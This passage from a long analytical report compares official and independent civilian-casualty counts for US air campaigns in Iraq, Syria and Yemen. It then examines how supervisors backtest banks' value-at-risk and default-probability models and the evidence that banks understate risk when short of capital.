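They rejected most of the others without watching any video. They closed about a quarter of the rejected cases because the report lacked details such as a specific location or a date within 48 hours. In more than half, they found no matching strike in the logs, or too many possible matches to choose between. Some of these searches failed because of basic mistakes. Khan found that a strike on a funeral had killed 11 people. The officer who looked for that strike checked the nearest cemetery, but the mourners had gathered at the family's house, as is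 customary.

Khan and her colleagues at the New York Times visited the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 37% of the cases that the military accepted, the allegation had come from an earlier ground investigation by journalists or aid and rights groups, and the official toll was close to theirs. In the other accepted cases, the reporters found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged. The close match suggests that evidence from the ground changed the official count, but it does not prove that the military counts well after a site visit, since officers may have adopted the outsiders' figures.

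Some errors were much larger. In July 2016, US special forces bombed what they took to be ISIS staging areas at Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation concluded that 7 to 24 civilians might have been among the dead. Khan documented more than 120 civilian deaths and found that the targets were houses where villagers were sheltering.

In January 2017, a planned strike on a supposed ISIS headquarters in Mosul killed 16 civilians in three homes. Planners had expected no civilian casualties. Officers rejected a report of the deaths after watching 82 seconds of video, and the Pentagon accepted the deaths only in September 2020, after years of inquiries from a newspaper. Until then, a backtest would have shown no error in the planners' estimate, because the official count was also zero.

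### Missing evidence and bias

The official count omits some deaths because the military had no evidence of them, and others because of how officers treated the evidence they had. Most causes of undercounting involve some of both.

| Cause | Missing evidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No site visits | ISIS held the ground | Officers rarely sought out witnesses, even later |
| Overhead video | Cameras cannot see into buildings | Officers treated clean video as evidence that nobody died |
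| Unlogged strikes | Staff entered some strikes wrongly or not at all | Officers trusted logs that they knew had gaps |
| Definition of a combatant | Fighters wore no uniform | Officers presumed that unidentified people were fighters |
| Local witnesses | Some reports were vague or false | Officers believed similar claims more readily from Westerners |
| Incentives | None | Units often reviewed their own strikes |

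Investigators visited a site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. The lack of site visits was partly unavoidable. A military spokesman told Khan that investigators may be unable to visit sites or interview people in hostile territory. But journalists reached many of the same places soon after ISIS left.

Aircraft video is a poor substitute for a ground investigation when a strike hits a building. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. They also cite a Joint Staff review of 191 accepted incidents in the war against ISIS. Military sources helped identify 168 of these incidents, but reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties identified from 2015 to 2017. They explain that the military is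 good at spotting small incidents in the open but bad at spotting deaths inside buildings, where strikes tend to kill more people.

This blind spot would matter less if officers allowed for it. Suppose that witness reports put the chance of civilian deaths in a bombed house at 60%, and that video misses such deaths 90% of the time. If the video shows no civilian deaths, the chance is still 57% (0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4)), so the report remains credible. If video missed only half of them, the chance would fall to 43%, and officers would be right to reject the report. The figure of 19 in 21 may overstate the problem, since ground teams may have gone mainly to places where people disputed the video.

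McNerney and colleagues found that officers often rejected reports because military sources contained no sign of casualties. In practice, they required positive proof instead of a 51% probability. After a strike on a school in the Raqqa area in March 2017, officers rejected reports of civilian deaths because they had no photo or video evidence. They reversed the decision when Human Rights Watch supplied interviews with local people, including victims' relatives. In several other cases, officers changed their minds only after someone found more military footage.

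The logs were less reliable than officers claimed. An Air Force captain told Khan and Gopal that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. Analysts told them the coalition had probably not hit the main bridge in Qaiyara because the nearest logged strike was 150 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the bridge. McNerney and colleagues found that staff typed some entries by hand, that some members of the casualty cell could not open the network that held official strike assessments, and that one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of a video database.

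Officers' distrust of local witnesses is harder to excuse by a lack of evidence. Wilke describes a report based on a Facebook tribute to a man killed with his wife and four children after they moved to another neighbourhood. Officers dismissed it as "a single, low-quality source". In another case, officers accepted an American aid worker's report that eight civilians had died, even though video showed no sign of casualties. The comparison is imperfect because the aid worker may have given more detail. But Wilke finds the same pattern across many files and concludes that officers usually believed local civilians only when military records or Westerners supported them.

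Deaths the military knows about can still be missing from the civilian count if it classifies the dead as combatants. In September 2015, the coalition bombed two houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew, and published video of the strike, describing it as an attack on a car-bomb factory. The official record treated the four as ISIS until Khan and Gopal raised the case. Misidentification was involved in only 4% of cases in the Pentagon's files but was a major factor at 17% of the sites Khan's team visited. Wilke nevertheless thinks the gap between the official and independent totals has more to do with how each side evaluates evidence than with who counts as a civilian.

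The evidence on incentives is mixed. Many units investigated their own strikes, and one special operations unit used a single paragraph to reject a report of up to nine deaths. An anonymous analyst told Khan that superiors would tell camera operators to look away when "they'd just hit a bad target". If this was common, the military was deliberately giving up its chance to count deaths, but this is one person's account. The files contain no finding of wrongdoing in any case, so fear of punishment may have been weak. The pressure to be accurate was also weak. Officers judged the report of civilian deaths in the Razzo strike credible within six weeks, but the coalition left them out of the public count for more than a year. A spokesman blamed "an administrative oversight".

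Some evidence counts against a general cover-up. Wilke found that about 75% of accepted allegations began with a report from inside the military. Khan found that 37% came from outside ground investigations, which is hard to reconcile with Wilke's figure. The two probably classify some cases differently, but staff clearly reported many incidents themselves. McNerney and colleagues also describe a team of ten who reconstructed three days of strikes to find out whether a coalition bomb had killed civilians.

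In one of Khan's cases, a harm threshold put pressure on planners before a strike. The Dutch air force, which struck a bomb factory in Hawija in 2015, would attack only if planners expected no civilian casualties. The planners changed their choice of weapons until their model predicted none. Such changes are a normal part of the method, but the model left out secondary explosions, and as many as 70 people died.

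### Errors in independent counts

The coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, argued in 2017 that outside reports were "vastly inflated". He said critics could not assess strikes in as much detail as the coalition did and often relied on scant information from questionable sources. He was right that outsiders have less access. They usually cannot see strike logs or aircraft video, and several forces may bomb a city in the same week. For this reason, Airwars classes 784 incidents as contested, and these involve almost as many deaths as its main estimate. If the coalition caused even a quarter of those deaths, the independent count would rise by about 2,000 to 3,000. If Airwars has wrongly blamed the coalition for some incidents it graded "fair", the count would fall.

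Local reports can also be false. *Calibrating violence* (Gregory, 2022) describes a rumour in Afghanistan that coalition troops had killed a village elder. An assessment team found him alive and filmed him. Armed groups have an interest in exaggerating civilian deaths. Several outlets may repeat one unreliable post, which makes it look better supported than it is. Researchers may also count a strike twice if reports give different dates or place names for it.

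Reported tolls for real incidents can also be too high. At al-Jadidah, the tolls in local reports were two to five times the number of deaths investigators confirmed after inspecting the site. But propaganda can be accurate, as when ISIS filmed the aftermath of the January 2017 strike on the three Mosul homes and the deaths in its video were real.

Independent counts also miss deaths. Khan and Gopal met a woman in Qaiyara whose two children had died in a strike that no public database recorded. The errors therefore include both overcounts and undercounts, and no one has measured which is larger across the whole campaign. Researchers can now tell more reliably whether two reports concern the same strike because, as Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reported, the US military gave Airwars the coordinates of 341 accepted incidents.

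Other investigations make it unlikely that Airwars' method explains most of the gap. In Raqqa in 2017, the coalition acknowledged 178 deaths, while a group led by Amnesty International and Airwars estimated 774 to 1,600 after three months of fieldwork. In Afghanistan in 2019, the United Nations, which often interviews victims and witnesses in person, counted 559 civilian deaths in US operations, and the US military counted 108.

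### Estimating a toll from several biased sources

Statisticians can combine conflicting reports without choosing one side's figure. Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, did this for the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, using 4,609 reports of losses, mostly military, from seven groups of sources that disagreed widely. In September 2022, for example, Russia's defence minister put Russian military deaths at 5,937, while Ukraine's defence ministry put Russian losses at 55,510.

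In simplified form, their model assumes that

log(reported losses) = log(true losses) + bias of the source

The model allows for each source to have a different bias for each side and each type of loss. It also uses the fact that losses build up over time, and it draws on better-reported categories to help fill gaps in others. It estimates that 76,687 Russian soldiers had died by 23 February 2023, with a 95% interval from 38,670 to 139,772. Russian sources reported about 0.3 deaths for each Russian soldier who died, and 4.3 for each Ukrainian soldier who died. Ukrainian sources reported nearly two Russian deaths for each actual one, though the interval for that figure is consistent with no bias.

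The reports alone cannot determine the true losses, because they would look exactly the same if those losses were half as large and every source had exaggerated by twice as much. Radford and colleagues resolve this by assuming that biases centre on zero, so that a source is treated as unbiased unless the data suggest otherwise. This assumption is reasonable when enemies exaggerate in opposite directions, but much less so when most sources miss the same deaths.

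The estimated toll in Iraq and Syria depends heavily on this assumption. The coalition's official count is 1,475, and the geometric midpoint of Airwars' range is about 10,500. A model with only these two sources, equally uncertain biases and an average bias of zero would put the toll at their geometric mean, about 3,900. This estimate implies that the coalition recorded 37% of deaths and that Airwars overstated them by a factor of 2.7. If the analyst instead assumed that Airwars was unbiased, the estimate would be about 10,500, and it would fit the two counts perfectly, as the first estimate does.

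A ground survey can help choose between them because it directly measures the bias for some strikes. Khan and Gopal found many deaths that the coalition had not acknowledged and some that Airwars had missed, which supports a figure well above 3,900. A larger survey of sites drawn at random from the strike logs and local reports could produce an estimate with a proper margin of error. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air operation, told the journalists that finding the truth would take both the military's view from above and interviews on the ground.

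### How forces in Afghanistan used their counts

Coalition forces in Afghanistan had begun counting more carefully after an air strike on the village of Azizabad in August 2008. Officials first reported no civilian deaths, then five, and eventually 33. The UN had found evidence of about 90. The embarrassment led the commander, General David McKiernan, to set up a two-person team to track civilian casualties. According to Gregory, the team was originally meant largely to help officials contest allegations.

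Commanders soon found other uses for the data. Military vehicles had killed or injured 199 civilians in road accidents between 2008 and 2010, so commanders told troops to drive more carefully. Troops had killed or injured another 388 civilians when using force against people they saw as threats, often at checkpoints. Under new guidance, troops were to slow approaching cars with barriers and use non-lethal weapons as warnings. Gregory calls this calibrating violence, meaning adjusting the amount of force rather than checking estimates against outcomes.

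Accurate counts also had a military purpose in Afghanistan. An economist working with the coalition found that attacks on its troops rose for 14 weeks after those troops caused civilian casualties. Commanders used such results to persuade soldiers that restraint would protect them. Even so, the small print of one briefing defined civilian casualties as women and children only.

Forces can learn only from the deaths they record. In more than half of the cases the military accepted in Iraq and Syria, someone had entered the target area after the weapon was fired, but these cases accounted for only 10% of acknowledged civilian casualties. At the sites Khan's team visited, the military's failure to detect civilians who were already there accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries.

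## Yemen in 2025: accepted incidents and missing ones

The 2025 US air campaign in Yemen allows a closer comparison of official and independent counts because it was short and caused few enough incidents to match one by one. From 15 March to 6 May, US forces bombed the Houthis, an Iran-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen, including the capital, Sanaa. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, sent Congress its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* in August 2026. In it, officials acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243, all in three operations in April 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents.

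The official total is 68% of Airwars' minimum, compared with at most 18% in Iraq and Syria. Other independent counts give similar results. The Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group, recorded at least 238 deaths, which would put the official total at 64% of its count. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) gives 213 deaths, but its count starts in December 2023, so the official total must be at least 72% of its 2025 deaths.

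### The three accepted incidents

| Incident | Official deaths | Airwars' minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 84 | −4 |
| Saada detention centre, 28 April | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| At least 27 other incidents | 0 | 69 | −69 |
| Total | 153 | 224 | −71 |

For the three strikes that the military accepted, the two counts differ by only two deaths overall. The other 69 missing deaths come from incidents that it has not accepted, so even a perfect recount of the accepted strikes would barely change the total.

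The military counted five civilian deaths in the Sanaa strike, more than the three to four Airwars first reported. Airwars now also lists five. The strike hit the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis, and local sources said at least three of his children died. The official figure for Ras Isa, an oil port where most of the dead were employees, is probably a little low. Airwars identified 84 victims by name and put the toll at 84 to 90 (Airwars, 2025).

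The exact match at Saada, where bombs hit a centre holding African migrants, is weaker evidence than it looks because the two counts probably share sources, and any error in those sources would appear in both. Reuters (2025) reported on the day of the strike that Houthi-run television was giving figures of 68 dead and 47 wounded, the same figures the Pentagon published 15 months later. Airwars also drew on Houthi television for its Saada entry, along with reports from rescue crews and other media. For Ras Isa, VOV World quoted Houthi claims of 80 dead and 170 injured, and the Pentagon's figures are 80 and 171.

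The casualty figures for Saada are somewhat suspect. The 68 dead and 47 wounded add up to 115, the number of migrants that the Houthi authorities said the centre held. Every migrant may have been killed or wounded, or someone may have calculated one figure by subtracting the other from the total. Houthi records later listed 61 dead and 56 injured.

The Pentagon says its assessors used US intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting for all three strikes. They interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, because the areas were contested. Officers in the war against ISIS had rejected many reports without visiting the sites. In Yemen, the military accepted two very large tolls without site visits, so lack of access does not have to produce a count of zero.

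The Pentagon also reversed two figures in its write-up. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured at Saada, but the paragraph below the table gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The table must be correct, since the total of 153 deaths requires 68 at Saada. A reader who relied on the paragraph would undercount the deaths by 21, far more than the Pentagon's entire disagreement with Airwars over the three strikes.

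### The missing incidents

On 1 February 2026, almost nine months after the campaign ended, the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 18 open cases in all, including three in Somalia. The Pentagon gives no dates, places or possible tolls for the 15 in Yemen.

If all 15 open cases are also on Airwars' list, at least 12 of Airwars' incidents are neither accepted nor under assessment. Officers may have rejected some of them, or treated several as one. The 27 or so missing incidents killed an average of 2.6 civilians each by Airwars' minimum count. At that rate, accepting all 15 open cases would add about 38 deaths and raise the official total to 191, or 85% of Airwars' figure. The actual increase could be quite different because death tolls vary widely between incidents.

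Three incidents outside the accepted group illustrate the range:

- On 8 April, strikes on Amin Muqbel, a residential area of the port city of Hodeidah, killed at least 13 people, according to Airwars. A mother and her four young children were among them.
- On 13 April, a strike on a ceramics factory near Sanaa killed at least three civilians and injured 10 to 29, by Airwars' count.
- The same day, a strike in a Sanaa neighbourhood killed one civilian and four to six Houthi leaders and members, as Airwars records.

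The Sanaa neighbourhood strike is the hardest of these to assess. One civilian among several Houthis is easy to miss, and Airwars could narrow the location only to the neighbourhood, which makes the strike harder to match with a military log. Neither problem explains why the Amin Muqbel strike is missing from the accepted list. Airwars has its exact location, and the strike's toll is more than twice the five deaths that the military accepted in Sanaa. It may be one of the 15 open cases.

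The military accepted 10% of the incidents Airwars recorded, but these included the two deadliest, so it acknowledged 68% of the deaths. The share of deaths is a better guide to the campaign's human toll. The share of incidents matters more for backtesting, because a prior estimate of zero would so far look correct in all 27 incidents the military has not accepted.

Converting incidents into a failure rate is also hard because sources disagree about how many strikes there were. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 US strikes, while Airwars cites an analysis with a figure above 1,000. Thirty incidents would be about 9% of the smaller number and less than 3% of the larger one. The sources probably define a strike differently, since one attack can involve many bombs.

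### Outside reports and the duty to publish

Airwars had submitted all three accepted incidents to the military. The 15 open cases also came from non-governmental organisations. In Somalia, the US command for Africa acted on six reports of civilian harm in 2025, two from civil society groups and four from open sources. By contrast, most accepted allegations in the war against ISIS came from within the military, by Wilke's count. One likely reason for the difference is that the US had no troops on the ground in Yemen to notice civilian deaths.

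The military might have looked into the three strikes even without Airwars. The attacks on the port and the detention centre made international news at once, and US Central Command said soon after the Saada strike that it was looking into the claims. A referral also did not guarantee a decision, as the 15 open cases show.

An older strike in Somalia is clearer evidence that outside information can change the count. The military first acknowledged that its April 2018 attack near El Burr killed a woman and a child. Civil society groups then supplied new information, and the command reviewed the video with new methods and interviewed more people. In 2025, it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The Pentagon's latest report also adds eight deaths from a January 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, for which assessors did visit the site and interview witnesses. The official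 count for any recent year may therefore still be rising seven or eight years later.

Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress each year how many civilians its operations killed. Amnesty International USA (2026) noted that, nearly a year after the Saada strike, Central Command had published no assessment of it. The annual report required by that law then gave a date, a place and a toll for each accepted strike, so outsiders could compare these entries with their own records.

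But the Pentagon's reporting duty sets a deadline for publishing a count, not for finishing the investigations behind it. The report was due on 1 May 2026 and reached Congress more than three months late. The Pentagon could meet its obligation with 15 Yemen cases still open, and it left any possible deaths in those cases out of its total. A reader who saw only the headline figure would not know that these cases existed.

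The Pentagon paid no condolence money for any of the three Yemen strikes and did not explain why. It describes such payments as voluntary and not an admission of wrongdoing. Acknowledging these deaths therefore cost the Pentagon little money, but brought public criticism.

### The people killed on boats

The official total also depends on who counts as a civilian. In 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) puts the deaths that year at more than 120, but the Pentagon counts no civilian casualties for the region.

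The Trump administration's reason is that the people on the boats were "narcoterrorists". In its casualty report, the Pentagon cites the parts of its law-of-war manual that distinguish civilians from combatants, but does not set out the legal argument. It says it leaves out civilians who lost their legal protection by engaging in hostilities. Turse writes that the administration has offered no evidence for its claim about the victims, and that experts call the attacks extrajudicial killings or murder. He also reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack, on 2 September 2025, may have been victims of human trafficking.

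Counting 120 boat deaths as civilian would raise the official total by 78%, from 153 to 273. If outsiders instead added them to Airwars' Yemen figure, the official share of all these deaths would fall from 68% to 44%.

Better investigation might show who was on each boat and whether any of them were trafficking victims, but it could not settle the disagreement over whether smuggling drugs makes someone a lawful military target. How planners answer that question would also affect a harm threshold based on expected civilian deaths. If they classed everyone aboard as a combatant, they would estimate zero civilian deaths before each strike, however many people they could see, and no strike would need escalation on those grounds.

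Less controversial rules also limit the count. It covers only deaths from US-operated weapons in one calendar year, plus updates to earlier years. *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) reports that a US missile killed up to 168 people at an Iranian primary school in the first days of the 2026 war. Those deaths belong in next year's report.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre

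While these cases were pending, the Pentagon was dismantling much of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires it to run. The Center opened in 2023 to train military commands and give them expert help in preventing and assessing civilian harm. Turse obtained an unreleased report by the Center showing that its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine (seven civilians and two members of the military) by the end of the year. Officials told him that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the school strike.

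In a May review of the wider civilian-protection programme, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Army had stopped funding a database for storing reports of civilian harm in a standard form. Three of the Center's nine legal duties were supposed to rely on this database. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that it could have helped to check reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, which the US commander there said he had no means to corroborate. But the database, due to open in October 2025, was never a working tool, and user tests had found serious problems with it.

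The programme was also struggling before the cuts. Many parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for each task until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. Offices reported their own progress through an online tool, and the inspector general criticised the committee for relying on these reports without reliable checks. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the reports against documents, but the inspector general could not confirm this because Pentagon officials refused access to the tool. One official said the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate.

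The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said no plan was needed because the Pentagon had appointed the senior official the law requires and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee compliance and that the Center must perform specific duties, and left the recommendation unresolved.

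Critics thought the inspector general had been too gentle. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called the findings a "whitewash", and Just Security noted concerns about the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. If anything, those concerns make the report's criticisms more credible, because a politically loyal office would have had little reason to exaggerate them.

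It is unclear how much the cuts contributed to the missing Yemen incidents. One military command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, the month the bombing began, but the inspector general does not name the command. The cuts may have slowed the assessments, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the military had also left most of Airwars' incidents in Iraq and Syria unacknowledged long before the Center existed.

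The AI assistant the Center developed to speed up assessments could help if cases are waiting for someone to read reports and match them with strike records. It could not replace witness interviews or site visits, and a faster process could reject valid reports more quickly. The Pentagon could test the assistant on old cases whose outcome changed when better evidence arrived, such as El Burr, to see whether it would have flagged deaths the original assessors missed.

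## Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks record their trading gains and losses every day, so supervisors can compare their risk estimates with outcomes in a way that critics say the US military never did. Banks also have a clear financial reason to keep the estimates low. International rules require them to fund part of their business with capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Large banks are allowed to use their own models to estimate their risk, and a lower estimate usually means they need less capital. These estimates determine the size of a safety margin, whereas estimates compared with a harm threshold determine who makes a decision.

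For trading, the best-known estimate is value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank expects to exceed on a small share of days. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $50 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. Supervisors call such a day an exception. Banks usually calculate VaR from one to three years of past market data. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation, so a bank that assumes a standard deviation 20% below the true one will report a VaR 20% too low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, point out that banks have wide discretion over such assumptions.

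### The Basel backtesting rule

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes standards that national authorities adopt. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank counts its exceptions over the past 250 trading days, about a year, using the 99% one-day VaR. A day with no VaR figure also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by losing data. The total puts the bank in one of three zones, which determines a multiplier for its capital requirement.

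| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5–9 | 1.70 for five, 1.76 for six, 1.83 for seven, 1.88 for eight, 1.92 for nine |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Multipliers used to range from 3 to 4 and applied to VaR. The Basel Committee now bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but the backtest still uses VaR.

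An accurate model can fail this test by bad luck. If each day independently has a 1% chance of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

(250 choose k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

A bank with an accurate model has an 8.1% chance of zero exceptions, 20.5% of one, 25.7% of two, 21.5% of three and 13.4% of four, or 89.2% in total. The remaining 10.8% is the chance that it has five or more and incurs a penalty even though its model is accurate.

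Now suppose the model's true coverage is 98%, so losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 gives probabilities of 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7% for zero to four exceptions. The bank therefore stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these probabilities for several levels of coverage. The second column below shows by how much VaR would be too low at each level if gains and losses were normally distributed.

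| True coverage | Understatement of VaR | Expected exceptions | Chance of staying green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 96% | 25% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A full year of data therefore reveals large understatements reliably and small ones about half the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If penalties began at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate models would incur one, but a model with 98% coverage would avoid one 76% of the time. The Committee uses an amber zone because results in that range could come from accurate or inaccurate models, and it encourages supervisors to ask for more information before they act.

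A bank that deliberately understates its risk faces a mild penalty, because the Committee set the multipliers to restore roughly the capital that a faulty model leaves out. Suppose a bank reports 80% of its true risk, which would produce about eight exceptions a year. Its multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.88, so its capital requirement becomes 0.8 × 1.88 ÷ 1.50, or about 1.00 times what an accurate model would have required. If its multiplier doesn't rise, the bank holds 20% less capital than it should. The highest multiplier is only a third above the lowest, so a bank that reports less than 75% of its risk holds too little capital even after the maximum increase. The stronger deterrents are extra scrutiny and the supervisor's power to stop the bank using its model.

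### Trading risk when capital is short

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks understate their trading risk more when they are short of capital. They collected value-at-risk (VaR) figures and exceptions, which are days when losses exceeded VaR, for 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, covering 497 bank-quarters. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They estimate that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%.

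Greater risk-taking should not produce this result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have one exception in 100 days. The researchers also compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill, and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. There could still be an honest explanation if some banks' models became less accurate just as their capital fell. The financial crisis of 2007–09 could have caused both at the least prepared banks.

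A bank with few recent exceptions has a reason to estimate its risk cautiously, so that it stays in the green zone. A bank with four or more in the past three quarters will probably enter the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from a low estimate. Consistent with this, banks with up to three recent exceptions averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38.

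This comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the jump suggests. The higher group contains only 24 observations, and a bank whose model has just failed four times may just have a bad model. The researchers argue that model quality should not change abruptly at the boundary, and the gap was almost as large when they compared only banks with two to seven recent exceptions. Low capital was also associated with a larger rise in exceptions above the boundary than below it, as the incentive explanation predicts, though that estimate is imprecise (p = 0.06).

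Most of the evidence comes from the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Without the crisis quarters, the effect is indistinguishable from zero once the analysis controls for differences between banks and quarters. Incentives may have mattered only when capital was scarce, but the same pattern would appear if unprepared banks suffered losses and model failures together. The result still held without data from 2007, when sudden market changes were most likely to make honest estimates wrong.

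Understating risk is more attractive in a crisis because the backtest penalizes banks only after a delay. The bank saves capital when it is expensive and pays any penalty later, perhaps when capital is cheaper. Counting exceptions over a full year also makes a short period of understatement harder to detect. Under the bell-curve assumption, a bank that understates VaR by 20% for one quarter and reports accurately for the other three stays in the green zone about two-thirds of the time. Begley and colleagues suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was at the time, and comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter.

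### What a count of exceptions can miss

The banks' risk estimates were too high in calm years and far too low in the crisis. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, against an expected 0.63. Over the whole period the average was 0.54, so they looked well calibrated overall. The Basel probabilities are only approximate here because they assume that days are independent, and the exceptions were clustered.

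The rule can reward inflated estimates because it penalises banks only for having too many exceptions. Reporting a high VaR raises a bank's capital requirement but protects it from scrutiny, which may be worthwhile if the bank has capital to spare. The supervisor then learns less from the figure. A bank that reports twice its true VaR could double its risk without changing its report, and its exceptions would rise only to the normal rate.

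A count of exceptions also ignores their size. Suppose a trading strategy loses $1 billion on one day in 1,000 and makes a small profit on the rest. Its correct 99% VaR is zero. The loss has a 78% chance of not happening in a given year, and if it does happen, it adds one exception and can leave the bank in the green zone. Expected shortfall includes such a loss if the model does, but 250 days of results are little help in checking whether the model gives it the right probability.

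Supervisors can get more information by testing smaller units and using more of each day's data. A trading desk must switch to a standard formula if, in a year, it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% confidence or more than 30 at 97.5%. The first limit is generous, since a desk with true coverage of only 95% would pass it 52% of the time. Another test compares the risk model's daily gains and losses with those from a full revaluation of the desk's positions. If the correlation is below 0.7, the desk loses permission to use its model. Because this test uses all 250 days, not just the two or three with an exception, it can reveal missing risks before they cause a large loss, but it cannot show whether the bank has assumed the right probability of a crash.

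### Different estimates for the same borrower

Backtesting is harder for loans because a bank may wait years to see enough defaults. Many large banks use internal models to estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that it will default within a year. The models rely mainly on companies' accounts, and sometimes also on judgements about matters such as management quality. A formula converts the PD into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital against the weighted value of the loan.

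A faster check is to compare the estimates of banks that have lent to the same company. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) did this using US data on syndicated loans, which several banks share, covering 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. Since a probability of default (PD) describes the borrower, all the banks should arrive at a similar figure. But one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's averaged 69% above it.

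Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of the probability of default (PD). A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated PD about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.70%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point. For a typical loan, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% would reduce the risk weight from 90% to 75%.

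Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations. Poor modelling should scatter estimates in both directions, not pull them down. A bank that is always relaxed about risk might hold little capital and give low estimates, but the pattern also appeared when they compared each bank with itself over time. Banks might choose to join loans they consider unusually safe, but the pattern was even stronger among banks that had arranged new loans, and those banks have other reasons to take part. It was also stronger for loans to private companies, where banks have more room for judgement, and for loans that made up a larger part of a bank's portfolio.

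The PDs of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their reports. Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so their study shows that some banks' estimates were low relative to others', but not which banks were right. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found wide differences among nine large US banks, but only a few set PDs that were systematically higher or lower than the rest.

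### German loans that defaulted more often than predicted

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on both estimated default risk and actual defaults at 45 German banks that began using internal models for capital requirements after a 2007 reform. The banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. The banks also reported probabilities of default for portfolios still waiting to move, but those estimates did not affect capital requirements.

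| Loans from the same 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Yearly loan records | Average PD | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD sets capital | 237,985 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| PD does not yet set capital | 59,000 | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The estimates used to set capital requirements were about a third too low, while the others were slightly too high. A recession that surprised the banks should have made both groups of estimates look too low. Because the groups contained different borrowers, the researchers also compared estimates for companies with loans in both groups. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default was 22–29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement.

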